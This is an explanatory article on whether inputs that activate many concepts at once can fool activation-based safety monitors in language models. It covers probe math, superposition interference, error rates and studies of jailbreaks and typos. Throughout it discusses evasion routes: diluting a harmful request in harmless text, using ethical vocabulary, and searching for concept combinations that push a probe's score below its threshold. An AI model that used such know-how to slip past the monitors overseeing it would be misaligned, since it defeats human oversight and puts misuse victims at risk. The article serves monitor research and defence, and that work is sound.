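# Can inputs that activate many concepts at once fool activation-based safety monitors?

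## What an activation monitor reads, and four ways an input can be dense

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads the numbers a large language model computes as it processes text and checks them for signs of danger, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. The main alternative is a text monitor, usually a second language model that reads the conversation. Text monitors can be precise, but Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* that calling a second model at every step of a long task adds cost and delay. Google DeepMind already runs activation monitors in Gemini (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026), and OpenAI introduced them for two models in July 2026 (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

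Models appear to represent more concepts than their internal vectors have dimensions, so the concepts have to overlap. An input that activates many concepts at once might therefore disturb a monitor's reading of the one it is meant to detect. This could raise the reading and cause a false alarm, or lower it and let a harmful request through.

### From text to a score

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has thousands of entries in a large model, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses a token's vector and information from earlier tokens to compute an update, which it adds to that token's vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. A 500-token prompt in an 80-layer model therefore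 produces 40,000 activations, each of which depends on all the text before its token.

The simplest monitor is a linear probe. It scores one activation *h* by the formula

score = *w*·*h* + *b*

where *w* is a list of weights as long as *h*, the dot means "multiply the entries pairwise and add up the products", and *b* is a constant. With the toy activation *h* = (2, −1, 0.5), weights *w* = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and *b* = −1, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5. Most probes then pass the score through the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1; here 0.5 becomes about 0.62. If the result lies above a chosen threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. Geometrically, *w* is a direction, and the score measures how far the activation extends along it.

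To find *w* and *b*, developers run texts labeled "harmful" or "harmless" through the model, save the activations, and adjust *w* and *b* until the harmful examples score high and the harmless ones low. The model itself doesn't change. The labels often cover a whole conversation, while the probe produces a score for every token, so developers also need an aggregation rule to combine the scores into one. Many monitors are more complex than a weighted sum. Alfano and colleagues use a small recurrent network with about 350,000 adjustable numbers, which carries information forward from earlier tokens.

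A probe's weights encode whatever distinguished the two sets of training examples, which may or may not be harm. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also caution in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a successful probe shows only that a property can be read from the activations, not that the model uses it.

### Two kinds of error

Suppose a developer tests a monitor on nine inputs. (The scores are invented.) The five harmless inputs score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.70, and the four harmful ones score 0.30, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that the monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that it fails to flag. Both depend on the threshold:

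| Threshold | Harmless inputs flagged | False-alarm rate | Harmful inputs missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 2 of 4 | 50% |

Researchers also use a single number that does not depend on the threshold, usually the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The nine inputs form 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the harmful input has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85.

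Developers tend to fix a very low false-alarm rate first and then measure how much harm the monitor still catches, because harmful turns are rare. OpenAI estimates that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with its model GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. Even if a monitor caught all of those turns, a false-alarm rate of 1% would make it flag about 1,000 harmless turns as well, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false.

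Alfano and colleagues note that blocking too many conversations makes a service unusable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a notice about a later and more capable model, acknowledges that its safety checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. Because of such disruption, Kramár and colleagues give false alarms the most weight when they choose a threshold. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) set thresholds for several of their classifiers so that each would flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Alfano and colleagues allowed a false-alarm rate of 5%, but measured it on harmless material they had chosen for its difficulty, so the teams' percentages are not comparable.

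### Why developers use probes anyway

Probes add little computation because the model already computes its activations to answer the user, so the only extra work is the weighted sum. Alfano and colleagues measured a 0.6% loss of output speed with 64 simultaneous users when their monitor ran on one additional graphics processor.

Because a probe takes little compute, it is a natural first stage in a cascade, in which one monitor checks everything and passes some cases to a second monitor that uses more compute. The designs differ in which cases they pass on. Kramár and colleagues rely on the probe when its score is very high or very low and use a language model only for scores in between. The language model handled under 10% of inputs, and the pair missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone. Cunningham and colleagues pass on whatever the probe flags. Since a flag leads to a second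 check rather than a refusal, their first stage can have a much higher false-alarm rate than the system as a whole. OpenAI pauses the answer on the user's screen while a separate system checks whether the content is harmful.

In a cascade, a miss at the first stage is therefore worse than a false alarm. A false alarm uses some extra computation and perhaps causes a short delay. When only flagged cases go forward, a miss is final, because no later stage examines the input. OpenAI reduces this risk by running older topic classifiers alongside the activation-based ones and escalating if any of them fires. So crowded inputs are more worrying when they lower a probe's reading than when they raise it, at least where a second stage follows the probe.

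In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise "high-stakes" conversations, meaning ones that could lead to significant real-world harm. This category is broader than misuse, since an honest medical question can qualify. The probes read layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. The training data were about 8,000 examples written by another model, GPT-4o. The team removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort with confidence, to keep the probes from learning a list of alarming words.

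The best probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91 on six datasets unlike the training data, including medical transcripts and prompts written to provoke bad behaviour. They matched medium-sized language models that used roughly a million times as much computation. Detection at a low false-alarm rate matters more for deployment, and at a rate of 1% the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Some of the shortfall came from unfamiliar data. McKenzie and colleagues report that adding just 32 labelled examples from the target setting raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that 256 examples raised it above 0.97.

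The team also wrote about a hundred awkward prompts by hand. One asked whether it was wrong to have gone out by the emergency exit doors to pick up a food delivery. The probe classified it as high-stakes, but not when the word "emergency" was removed. Another asked for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people in the street. Wrapping a harmful request in harmless text like this could lower the score. These cases were hand-picked and give no failure rate, but they show that a probe's score for one thing can rise or fall when something else in the text changes.

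### Concepts as directions

Unrelated content may move a probe's reading partly because of correlations the probe learned in training. Most texts that mention an "emergency" involve high stakes, so a probe that gives the word some weight will usually be right. Another possible cause, and the one behind the concern about dense inputs, is how the model arranges its concepts.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the standard picture, in which a concept (the paper calls it a "feature") is a property of the input that the model represents as a direction in activation space. "In French" might be one direction and "about money" another. The activation is the sum of the active concepts' directions, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present. The best-known evidence is that the word vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for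 "woman", is close to the vector for "queen".

A space with *n* dimensions can hold at most *n* directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. A model can therefore store more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Because the directions overlap a little, each active concept makes some others look slightly active too. This interference means that a probe reading along one direction also picks up a little of the concepts whose directions overlap with it.

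Elhage and colleagues gave a tiny network five concepts to store in two dimensions. When the concepts were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and spread their directions out like the corners of a pentagon. So superposition helps as long as few concepts are active together, a condition that a crowded input would break. These were toy networks trained on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over to real ones.

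In the toy network, the experimenters picked the concepts. Nobody has a list of a real model's concepts, so researchers estimate one with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a small number of them. The number of dictionary entries in use is an estimate of how many concepts are active. Shi and colleagues give several reasons to treat this estimate with caution. The designer chooses the size of the dictionary, and one entry may cover half a concept or two concepts. A dictionary for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries, of which roughly 12 million were ever in use, and neither figure is the number of concepts in Claude. Some designs fix the number of active entries for every activation, so their counts can't show that one input is more crowded than another.

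### What "dense" can mean

An input can be dense in at least four ways, and they threaten a monitor by different routes.

The worry as stated is about concept density, the number of concepts active in a single activation vector, usually written *k*. For example, the vector at the last word of a sarcastic French limerick about a chemist's tax return may have to represent the language, tone, verse form, profession and money at once. Interference occurs within that one vector, at a single token.

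Long inputs pose a different problem. A 300-page contract may not produce a single crowded activation, but the monitor must combine the scores for perhaps 200,000 tokens into one. The aggregation rule determines what can go wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, smooth scores over neighbouring tokens because a single outlier could otherwise flag the entire text. Kramár and colleagues treat long inputs as a separate problem, and found that probes trained on short texts did badly on them.

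An input can also be dense through dilution, when a small harmful part sits among much harmless text. The Barcelona prompt is an example in a single sentence, so dilution doesn't require length, though a longer input has more room for harmless text.

Finally, someone may combine concepts on purpose, choosing the surrounding content for its effect on the monitor. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe could fail on prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering", which use ethical vocabulary in an unethical request. That phrase is short and isn't obviously dense. The effect depends on which concepts are present, and their number may matter very little.

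A real input can be dense in several of these ways at once, so it is easy to attribute an effect to the wrong one. For example, a monitor's failure on long documents is not evidence that interference between concepts caused the failure. To show that interference is the cause, an experimenter would have to vary *k* while holding length and the share of harmful text fixed.

### The worry in four premises

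Written out as an argument, the worry needs all of the following:

1. Other active concepts shift the monitor's reading of the dangerous concept.
2. Dense or unusual inputs activate more concepts at once than ordinary inputs do.
3. The resulting shift is large enough to carry a score across the threshold.
4. An attacker can choose the direction of the shift.

Each of these claims needs its own kind of evidence. If concepts are overlapping directions, it follows almost entirely from algebra that they shift a linear reading. Testing whether dense inputs activate more concepts requires counting the active concepts, which brings in all the problems with autoencoders. This claim could easily be false, because a page of jumbled topics might activate a few concepts at one word and different ones at the next. Many concepts would then be active across the text, but only a few in any single vector.

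The size of the shift has to be measured on actual monitors, at the thresholds their developers use. In the table above, with the threshold at 0.50, a shift of 0.15 could turn the harmless input at 0.40 into a false alarm or the harmful one at 0.60 into a miss, but the harmful input at 0.95 would still be flagged. Because a probe is trained on real activations, which already contain the everyday amount of interference, only interference beyond that, or of an unfamiliar kind, should make it less accurate.

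Crowding an input with concepts would become a method of attack only if the attacker could control which way those concepts move the monitor's score. Without that control, the extra concepts may raise the score as easily as lower it, and raising it draws attention to the attacker. An attacker who had that control wouldn't need a crowded input, since a few well-chosen concepts could have the same effect as many. The "emergency exit" prompt also suggests that crowding is unnecessary, because one word in a short, harmless question was enough to produce a false alarm.

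## How other active concepts shift a linear reading

The first premise takes one line of algebra. In the standard picture an activation is the sum *h* = *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + …, where *a*ⱼ is the direction of concept *j* and *z*ⱼ is its strength (zero if the concept is absent). Call the weights of a linear probe for concept *i* its probe vector, *b*ᵢ. Leaving aside the probe's constant, this gives

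reading of *i* = *z*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ·*a*ᵢ) + Σ *z*ⱼ(*b*ᵢ·*a*ⱼ)

where Σ adds up one term for each other active concept *j*. Scale the probe vector so that *b*ᵢ·*a*ᵢ = 1, and the first part is simply the strength of concept *i*. The rest is interference. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call a term positive interference when the overlap *b*ᵢ·*a*ⱼ is above zero, because the presence of *j* then inflates the reading of *i*. When the overlap is below zero, *j* deflates the reading. A real activation also contains material that no list of concepts accounts for, and Shi and colleagues add a residual term for it, which can push either way.

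The pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy network shows both effects. Neighbouring concept directions overlap by 0.31, and those further apart by −0.81. If each concept's direction is its probe vector and the alarm threshold is 0.5, an absent concept causes a false alarm when both its neighbours are active, because its reading is 0.62. A concept that is present together with one of the far corners is missed, because its reading drops from 1 to 0.19. When all five concepts are equally active, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, as if no concept were active. Shi and colleagues describe the same collision for three directions at 120 degrees to each other and point out that no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

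In two dimensions, the overlaps between concept directions are very large. A language model has thousands of dimensions and much smaller overlaps, so the shift in a linear reading depends on how quickly many small terms add up.

### An illustration with random directions

As a hypothetical example, suppose activations have *d* = 4,096 entries, every active concept has strength 1, and the directions are random. The probe vector is again the concept's own direction, and the alarm goes off when the reading exceeds 0.5, midway between the ideal readings for an absent and a present concept.

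Two random directions in this space overlap by about 1/√4096, or 0.016, and the overlap is as likely to be negative as positive. The contributions of *k* other concepts therefore partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of √(*k*/*d*). Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, derives this spread and shows that the sum closely follows a bell curve, which makes the error rates easy to work out:

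| Other active concepts (*k*) | Standard deviation of interference | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |
| 200 | 0.22 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 16% | 16% |

The two error rates are equal because a false alarm requires a shift of +0.5 when the concept is absent, and a miss requires a shift of −0.5 when it is present. So in this version, crowding makes the reading noisier without biasing it. Going from 50 to 200 active concepts only doubles the spread, but it multiplies the false-alarm rate by nearly 4,000. The AUROC barely changes and is still 0.999 at *k* = 200, but the false-alarm rate of 1.2% would be far too high for a monitor that looks for rare events.

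The least realistic assumption here is that all active concepts are equally strong. In general, the variance of the interference is the sum of the squared strengths divided by *d*, so one concept at strength 10 contributes as much as a hundred at strength 1. When Vompa trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, the strengths fell off steeply, with a few far above the rest. If that is typical, a handful of strong concepts produce most of the interference, and *k* is a poor guide to its size.

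### The same illustration with activations of constant length

In the example above, activations get longer as more concepts become active. The sum of *k* random directions of length 1 has a length of about √*k*, or about 7 for 50 concepts and 32 for 1,000. But many language models use an operation called RMSNorm to rescale each activation to a fixed length before the next layer uses it, so each added concept shrinks the contributions of all the others. A developer may rescale activations in the same way before training a probe.

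Suppose, then, that every activation is rescaled to the length it would have at *k* = 50, which multiplies it by √(50/*k*). The threshold stays at 0.5, midway between the average readings for absent and present concepts at *k* = 50. The interference has a standard deviation of 0.11 however many concepts are active, so the false alarm rate stays at 0.0003%. But the reading for a concept that is present falls from 1 at *k* = 50 to 0.5 at *k* = 200 and 0.22 at *k* = 1,000. The monitor therefore misses about half of the true cases at *k* = 200, where the reading is right at the threshold, and more than 99% of them at *k* = 1,000.

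The effect of many active concepts on a monitor's alarm rate can therefore depend on whether the probe reads activations before or after normalisation. Crowding causes both false alarms and misses when the probe reads raw activations, but almost only misses when it reads rescaled ones, and misses are the worse error at the first stage of a cascade.

A developer could easily overlook this failure. Vompa notes that normalisation multiplies the signal and the interference by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. Among inputs with 200 active concepts, the AUROC is still 0.999, and lowering the threshold to 0.25 would bring both error rates back to 1.2%. But the right threshold depends on *k*, which a simple probe can't determine. Vompa's simulations gave similar results with and without normalisation, but they counted a reading as successful whenever *some* threshold separated the present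 concepts from the absent ones. A deployed monitor usually applies one threshold to all inputs.

### How much width a linear reading needs

Garg and colleagues proved general bounds on how wide a layer must be to store *m* concepts if at most *k* are active at once and a linear probe for each concept has to come within a tolerance ε of the concept's true strength on every possible input. A width proportional to *k*² log *m* is enough, and a width proportional to (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) is necessary, with constants that depend on ε.

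In these formulas, the required width grows only with the logarithm of the total number of concepts, so a layer can store exponentially many concepts and still leave them all readable. But the required width also grows with the square of *k*, the number of concepts active at once. Doubling *k* therefore requires roughly four times the width, and the largest *k* at which a layer can guarantee accurate readings grows like the square root of its width.

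The proof that *k*² is enough gives each concept a random direction and uses that direction as the concept's probe vector. If every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/*k*, then *k* active concepts can shift a reading by at most *k* × ε/*k* = ε. Among *m* random directions in *d* dimensions, the largest overlap is about √(log *m*/*d*), which drops below ε/*k* once *d* is about *k*² log *m*/ε².

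To prove that no cleverer arrangement does much better, Garg and colleagues write all the overlaps *b*ᵢ·*a*ⱼ in a square table with one row for each probe and one column for each concept. The entries on the diagonal are close to 1. Because all the vectors have only *d* entries, the table has a rank of at most *d*, meaning that *d* of its rows determine all the others. A 2003 theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon shows that such a table must have some sizeable entries off the diagonal if *d* is too small. The rest of the argument turns these entries into a bad input:

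1. Applied to any sufficiently large group of concepts, Alon's theorem yields at least one pair in the group that interferes by more than ε/*k*.
2. If every large group contains such a pair, there must be a great many pairs. Turán's theorem, a result about networks, gives the minimum number.
3. There are so many that at least one probe has 2*k* concepts interfering with it this strongly.
4. At least *k* of those push in the same direction. An input that activates just these *k* concepts shifts the reading by more than ε.

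The constant and the sigmoid in a real probe do little to filter out this interference. The constant moves every score equally, and the sigmoid never changes which of two scores is higher. So if a probe with both can separate the inputs that contain a concept from those that don't, the weighted sum alone can too, at a different threshold. Garg and colleagues prove that essentially the same *k*² lower bound applies to this yes-or-no task. They leave open how much a second layer would help, so it is unclear how far the bound applies to monitors like the small recurrent network of Alfano and colleagues.

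Nonlinear decoders can do much better. One method from compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries, needs a width proportional only to *k* log(*m*/*k*). It searches for the combination of concepts with the smallest total strength that reproduces the entire activation. If "French" and "money" fully account for the activation, the method assigns no strength to "weapon", even if both overlap with it. A linear probe cannot make this correction because it applies the same weights whatever else is active. However, the method requires the full list of concept directions, which researchers lack for real models.

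Language models may use something like this search themselves. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the standard architecture for language models, can do such step-by-step decoding. A model could then use a concept that a linear probe can't read because too many others are active, though Vompa calls the link between this theory and real language models speculative. Vompa's one relevant test had mixed results. Replacing activations in Qwen3-4B with a standard autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's prediction error by 0.100. The increase was 0.041 with an encoder that finds the strongest concept, subtracts it and repeats this 32 times. Another iterative encoder brought no clear improvement.

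### What a probe can cancel

A probe can still work when two concepts' directions overlap. Garg and colleagues stress that the probe vector for one concept only has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other concepts, and doesn't have to point along that concept's own direction.

Suppose the direction for "weapon" is (1, 0) and the direction for "chemistry" is (0.6, 0.8). If the weapon probe uses the weapon direction, a text that activates only chemistry, at full strength, gives a reading of 0.6, which is a false alarm if the threshold is 0.5. Using the probe vector (1, −0.75) instead removes this interference without changing either concept's direction, because the reading is 1 for weapon and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for chemistry.

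However, the new probe vector has length 1.25, so unrelated concepts in other dimensions now interfere 25% more. In the earlier illustration with 200 active concepts, this would raise the false-alarm rate from 1.2% to about 3.5%. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case in which linear probes can read every concept even though nearly all the concept directions are almost parallel. They also prove that this is impossible if all the vectors must have a length close to 1.

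Training should find such corrections automatically if the examples require them. If the training set contains plenty of harmless chemistry, training pushes the weights towards cancelling chemistry's effect on the reading. If chemistry occurs only in the harmful examples, the probe learns to treat it as evidence of harm. If a concept never varies in the training data, the data doesn't determine how the probe should correct for it.

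A probe also can't cancel all interference. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) uses a lower limit on the average squared overlap across all probes and concepts, which holds for any choice of probe vectors scaled as above. When concepts far outnumber dimensions, this limit is close to 1/*d*, the average for random directions. No arrangement could therefore have much less interference on average than the random directions in the illustration. A particular concept may still have less interference than average, but others then have more.

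### Worst cases and ordinary inputs

The *k*² bound is a poor guide to how a single monitor will perform on typical text. It applies when all *m* probes must work on every combination of *k* concepts, including the one where all the interference has the same sign. Shi and colleagues caution that average accuracy on a particular kind of input can behave quite differently. The sum of *k* overlaps of similar size grows in proportion to *k* if they all have the same sign, but only like √*k* if their signs are random. Squaring these growth rates gives required widths of *k*² and *k*, respectively.

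Vompa makes this precise. For any one given set of active concepts, and random directions, a width proportional to *k* log *m* is enough for all *m* readings to be accurate with high probability. A monitor for a single concept needs even less, because the factor log *m* comes from requiring all the probes to succeed at once. The table shows what the formulas of the two papers give for a million concepts and a tolerance of 0.5:

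| Requirement | Sufficient width for *k* = 50 | Sufficient width for *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All readings accurate for every combination | 550,000 | 2,200,000 |
| All readings accurate for one given combination, with 99% probability | 7,600 | 15,300 |
| One reading accurate for one given combination, with 99% probability | 2,100 | 4,200 |

These widths are sufficient and may be larger than necessary, especially in the first row. Still, a model with a few thousand dimensions is too narrow to provide a guarantee against every combination, though it is more than wide enough for a single reading on an ordinary combination. Vompa checked the bell-curve approximation in simulations with up to 4,096 concepts in 64 to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials per setting. The approximation closely matched the observed failure rates where failures were rare, which is the range that matters for a monitor.

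An alarm can work with an inexact reading, as long as the reading falls on the correct side of the threshold. Borobia and colleagues prove that with *d*² concepts in random directions, a simple threshold recovers the exact set of active concepts with high probability as long as *k* stays below a constant times *d*/log *d*. At the same densities, any linear reading still has a typical error of at least the order of √(*k*/*d*), the spread in the first illustration.

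The same paper also reports the largest *k* at which every concept is still linearly readable in every combination of *k* concepts. The test used small sets of random directions, with twice as many concepts as dimensions. This worst-case limit was only about 8 at a width of 400, and across widths from 50 to 400 it grew almost exactly as the square root of the width (the exponent was 0.498), as the bound of Garg and colleagues implies. Typical errors would still be rare just past the limit. By the arithmetic of the first illustration, a random combination of nine concepts at width 400 would cause a false alarm only about 0.04% of the time.

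In all these results, the probability comes from drawing the directions at random. A trained model has one fixed set of directions, so a combination that misleads a probe will mislead it every time, and someone could search for it. Trained directions also may not resemble random ones. Borobia and colleagues tested this on 40 published sets of directions, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from weight matrices inside a small language model. Even with the best possible linear probes, all 40 had more interference than random sets of the same shape.

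The average difference was modest. Squared overlaps exceeded the theoretical minimum by 0.6% to 20%, compared with at most 0.05% for random sets. An excess of 20% would raise the false-alarm rate in the illustration from 1.2% to about 2% at *k* = 200. The worst case looks more alarming. In every published set, some combination of 13 to 45 active concepts was guaranteed to make at least one concept unreadable, while the matching random sets needed 4 to 40 more active concepts for the same guarantee. But at the autoencoders' normal operating densities, nearly every concept in the random sets also fails this test. The paper presents this as a worst-case result that does not show what fails in typical use. The analysis also used no text, so it does not show how often damaging combinations occur.

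Two sets of autoencoders with the same design and training data exist for one small model, one trained on the real model and the other on a copy with random weights. At all ten layers, the overlap was close to the theoretical minimum for the random copy and further above it for the real model. The excess therefore seems to reflect something the model learned about its concepts, and an obvious candidate is which concepts occur together.

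### Concepts that occur together

Random directions are the wrong model for concepts that tend to occur together, such as December and Christmas, or poison and dosage. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied how a small network represents such concepts in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each Wikipedia passage, then trained the network to compress this list into at most about a tenth as many numbers and reconstruct it. Using words as the concepts let the team know exactly which concepts were present, and kept them occurring together as they do in real writing.

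The network gave related words overlapping directions. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, and "Christmas" lay near "December". When a passage contained both words, interference from "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". When all twelve months were present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled. A passage that lists every month therefore shifts the reading of "Christmas" less than one that mentions only December, even though it activates more concepts.

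The network could hardly reconstruct the word "Beatles" when given that word alone. It did much better in real passages, and context improved the reconstruction in 81% of those that contained the word, because other words connected with the band raised the reading. Those words also raise the reading in passages that never mention the band. There, the network avoided false positives with a negative constant and a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A monitor has to prevent them with its threshold, which must be high enough that the concepts that usually appear with a dangerous one don't set off the alarm by themselves.

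Systematic overlaps add up much faster than random ones. If 20 active concepts each overlap with a probe by +0.03, only about twice the typical random overlap in 4,096 dimensions, they raise the reading by 0.6, enough for a false alarm in the illustration. Twenty concepts with random overlaps would shift it by about 0.07, up or down. A short text that stays close to a dangerous subject could therefore shift a monitor's reading more than a long list of unrelated topics, even if it activates far fewer concepts.

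Prieto and colleagues describe their setup as intentionally simple, and a network that compresses word lists is very different from a language model. But their network reproduces the clusters and circles that other researchers have found in real models, which makes it plausible that the same mechanism operates there. Networks relied on the mechanism more when compression was tight or when training used weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights.

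Rare concepts were harder to reconstruct linearly than frequent ones. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could reconstruct the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, while another 4,073 needed a non-linear decoder. This could be a problem for monitors, because dangerous subjects tend to be rare in ordinary text. But reconstructing a concept's value is harder than detecting its presence. Shi and colleagues describe two concepts that point in opposite directions in a one-dimensional space. The best linear decoder explains at most half of the variation in either concept, however rare they are. A threshold on the same number still detects each concept correctly, except when both are active and cancel out.

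Overlap between related concepts can also cause misses. If related concepts normally raise a reading, it is weaker when they are absent. Prieto and colleagues note that interference aligns less well with the signal when concepts occur in combinations unlike those in the training data. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", where "December" is not present to strengthen the reading for "Christmas". If monitors for harmful content depend on context in the same way, a dangerous request in an unlikely setting would score lower than the same request in a typical one, even if both texts contain the same number of concepts.

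## Whether unusual or crowded inputs activate more concepts

The second premise is that dense or unusual inputs activate more concepts at once than ordinary inputs do. Several published counts seem to support this, but most cover a whole text, while interference depends on how many concepts are active in a single activation.

### Three counts that are easy to confuse

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation *h* into a list of concept strengths,

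*z* = ReLU(*Wh* + *c*)

with one entry for every concept in its dictionary. Training determines the numbers in *W* and *c*, and ReLU leaves most concepts at zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activation as *Dz*, where each column of *D* is the direction of one concept. In the basic design, training adjusts *W*, *c* and *D* to make this sum as small as possible:

‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second penalizes active concepts, so a larger λ leaves fewer of them active. The number of non-zero entries in *z* is the estimate of *k* for that token.

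Suppose a text of three tokens activates concepts A, B and C at the first token, B, C and D at the second, and E, F and G at the third. Each token activates three concepts, but the whole text contains nine activations and seven distinct concepts. Both totals tend to grow as a text gets longer, even if no token has more than three active concepts. The number of activations grows in direct proportion to length. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, give the example of a 250-token conversation with about 128,000 activations, from 128 concepts per token in each of four layers.

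### What typos do to the count

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested whether unfamiliar text activates more concepts. They trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories contain almost no typos, so misspelled text is new to the model. The team then misspelled a growing share of the words, adding one typo to each, for example by swapping two neighbouring letters. The model reads one character at a time and the typos never changed a word's length, so the clean and misspelled stories had the same number of tokens.

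The number of distinct concepts activated rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words. When every word had a typo, the stories activated nearly 30% more concepts in layer 6 than the clean versions.

This is a count over the whole story, so it doesn't show that *k* rose. Suppose a typo in the three-token example changes the second token's concepts from B, C and D to D, H and I. The text now has nine distinct concepts instead of seven, an increase of 29%, but each token still has three. Typos might add concepts to each activation, or they might only make the activations less alike.

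Suresh and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger open model, with multiple-choice exam questions. Typos in 5% of the words cut its accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the number of active concepts rose with the share of typos. On a second set of questions, designed to exclude any that the model might have memorised, the number rose by up to 10.2% when 75% of the words had typos. The number of tokens (words or pieces of words) wasn't fixed here, and a misspelled word often splits into more tokens than the correct one, so extra tokens may account for some of the extra concepts.

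The team also combined two signs of unfamiliarity into what they call an energy score:

*F*(*h*) = ‖*h* − *Dz*‖²/*s* + Σ *z*ᵢ log((1 − *p*ᵢ)/*p*ᵢ)

The first part is the reconstruction error divided by *s*, the median error on the autoencoder's training data. In the second part, *p*ᵢ is the share of training examples in which concept *i* was active, so rare concepts count for more. With natural logarithms, a concept active in half of the examples adds nothing, one active in 10% adds 2.2 times its strength, and one active in 0.1% adds 6.9 times.

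In the small model, the average score was 527.9 for clean stories and 568.7 when half of the words had typos. Text in unusual styles also scored higher than clean stories, with modern poetry at 558.0 and Shakespeare at 600.4. In Llama, typos in 80% of the words raised the average from 771.8 to 858.9. Because the score describes single activations, its average doesn't automatically grow with length. But a higher score doesn't always mean more concepts, because the score also rises if an activation contains the same number of concepts but rarer or stronger ones, or if the autoencoder rebuilds the activation badly.

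### Jailbreak prompts

Suresh and colleagues come closer to measuring *k* in the same paper's work on jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model answer requests it should refuse. They tried 9,938 jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B, and a second model judged that 4,571 succeeded. For each prompt, they then counted the concepts in only the activation at the final token.

The team picked the 100 concepts most strongly correlated with jailbreak success. On average, 10.2 of these were active in a successful jailbreak and 5.3 in a failed one. Choosing the concepts this way produces some of the gap by itself. The count over all concepts avoids that problem, and it was also higher for successful jailbreaks. The two groups still overlapped a good deal, and a classifier that used only the number of additional concepts told them apart with 67.8% accuracy.

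This is evidence that *k* differs between successful and failed jailbreaks, but the experiment included no harmless prompts. A monitor has to distinguish jailbreaks from ordinary requests, whether or not the jailbreaks work, and the experiment can't show which of these two groups activates more concepts. It also doesn't establish why the successful prompts had more active concepts. A more elaborate prompt might both activate more concepts at its last token and be more likely to succeed.

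Suresh and colleagues interpret the extra concepts as camouflage that distracts the model from refusing. To counteract them, they trained the model further so that the concept strengths in successful jailbreaks moved towards the average for failed ones. On prompts held back from this training, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%, while the model's exam accuracy barely changed. But the training changed which concepts were active and how strongly, as well as how many. It may have worked by moving the model towards the state it is in when it refuses, in which case the number of concepts didn't matter.

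### What length does to the count

Later tokens in a long text have more context behind them, so *k* might rise as the text goes on. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) published an early measurement for Llama 3.1 8B in *Llama Scope*. They trained their autoencoders on texts of at most 1,024 tokens, with an average of 50 active concepts per token, then tested them on 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens of these documents, the average was 55 and the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data.

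The number of concepts per token therefore rose by only 10% when the text became eight times longer. By the earlier calculation for random directions, that would raise a false-alarm rate of 1.2% at *k* = 200 to about 1.5%. Even the 10% increase may not be real, because the autoencoders had not been trained on such long texts and reconstructed their activations less accurately.

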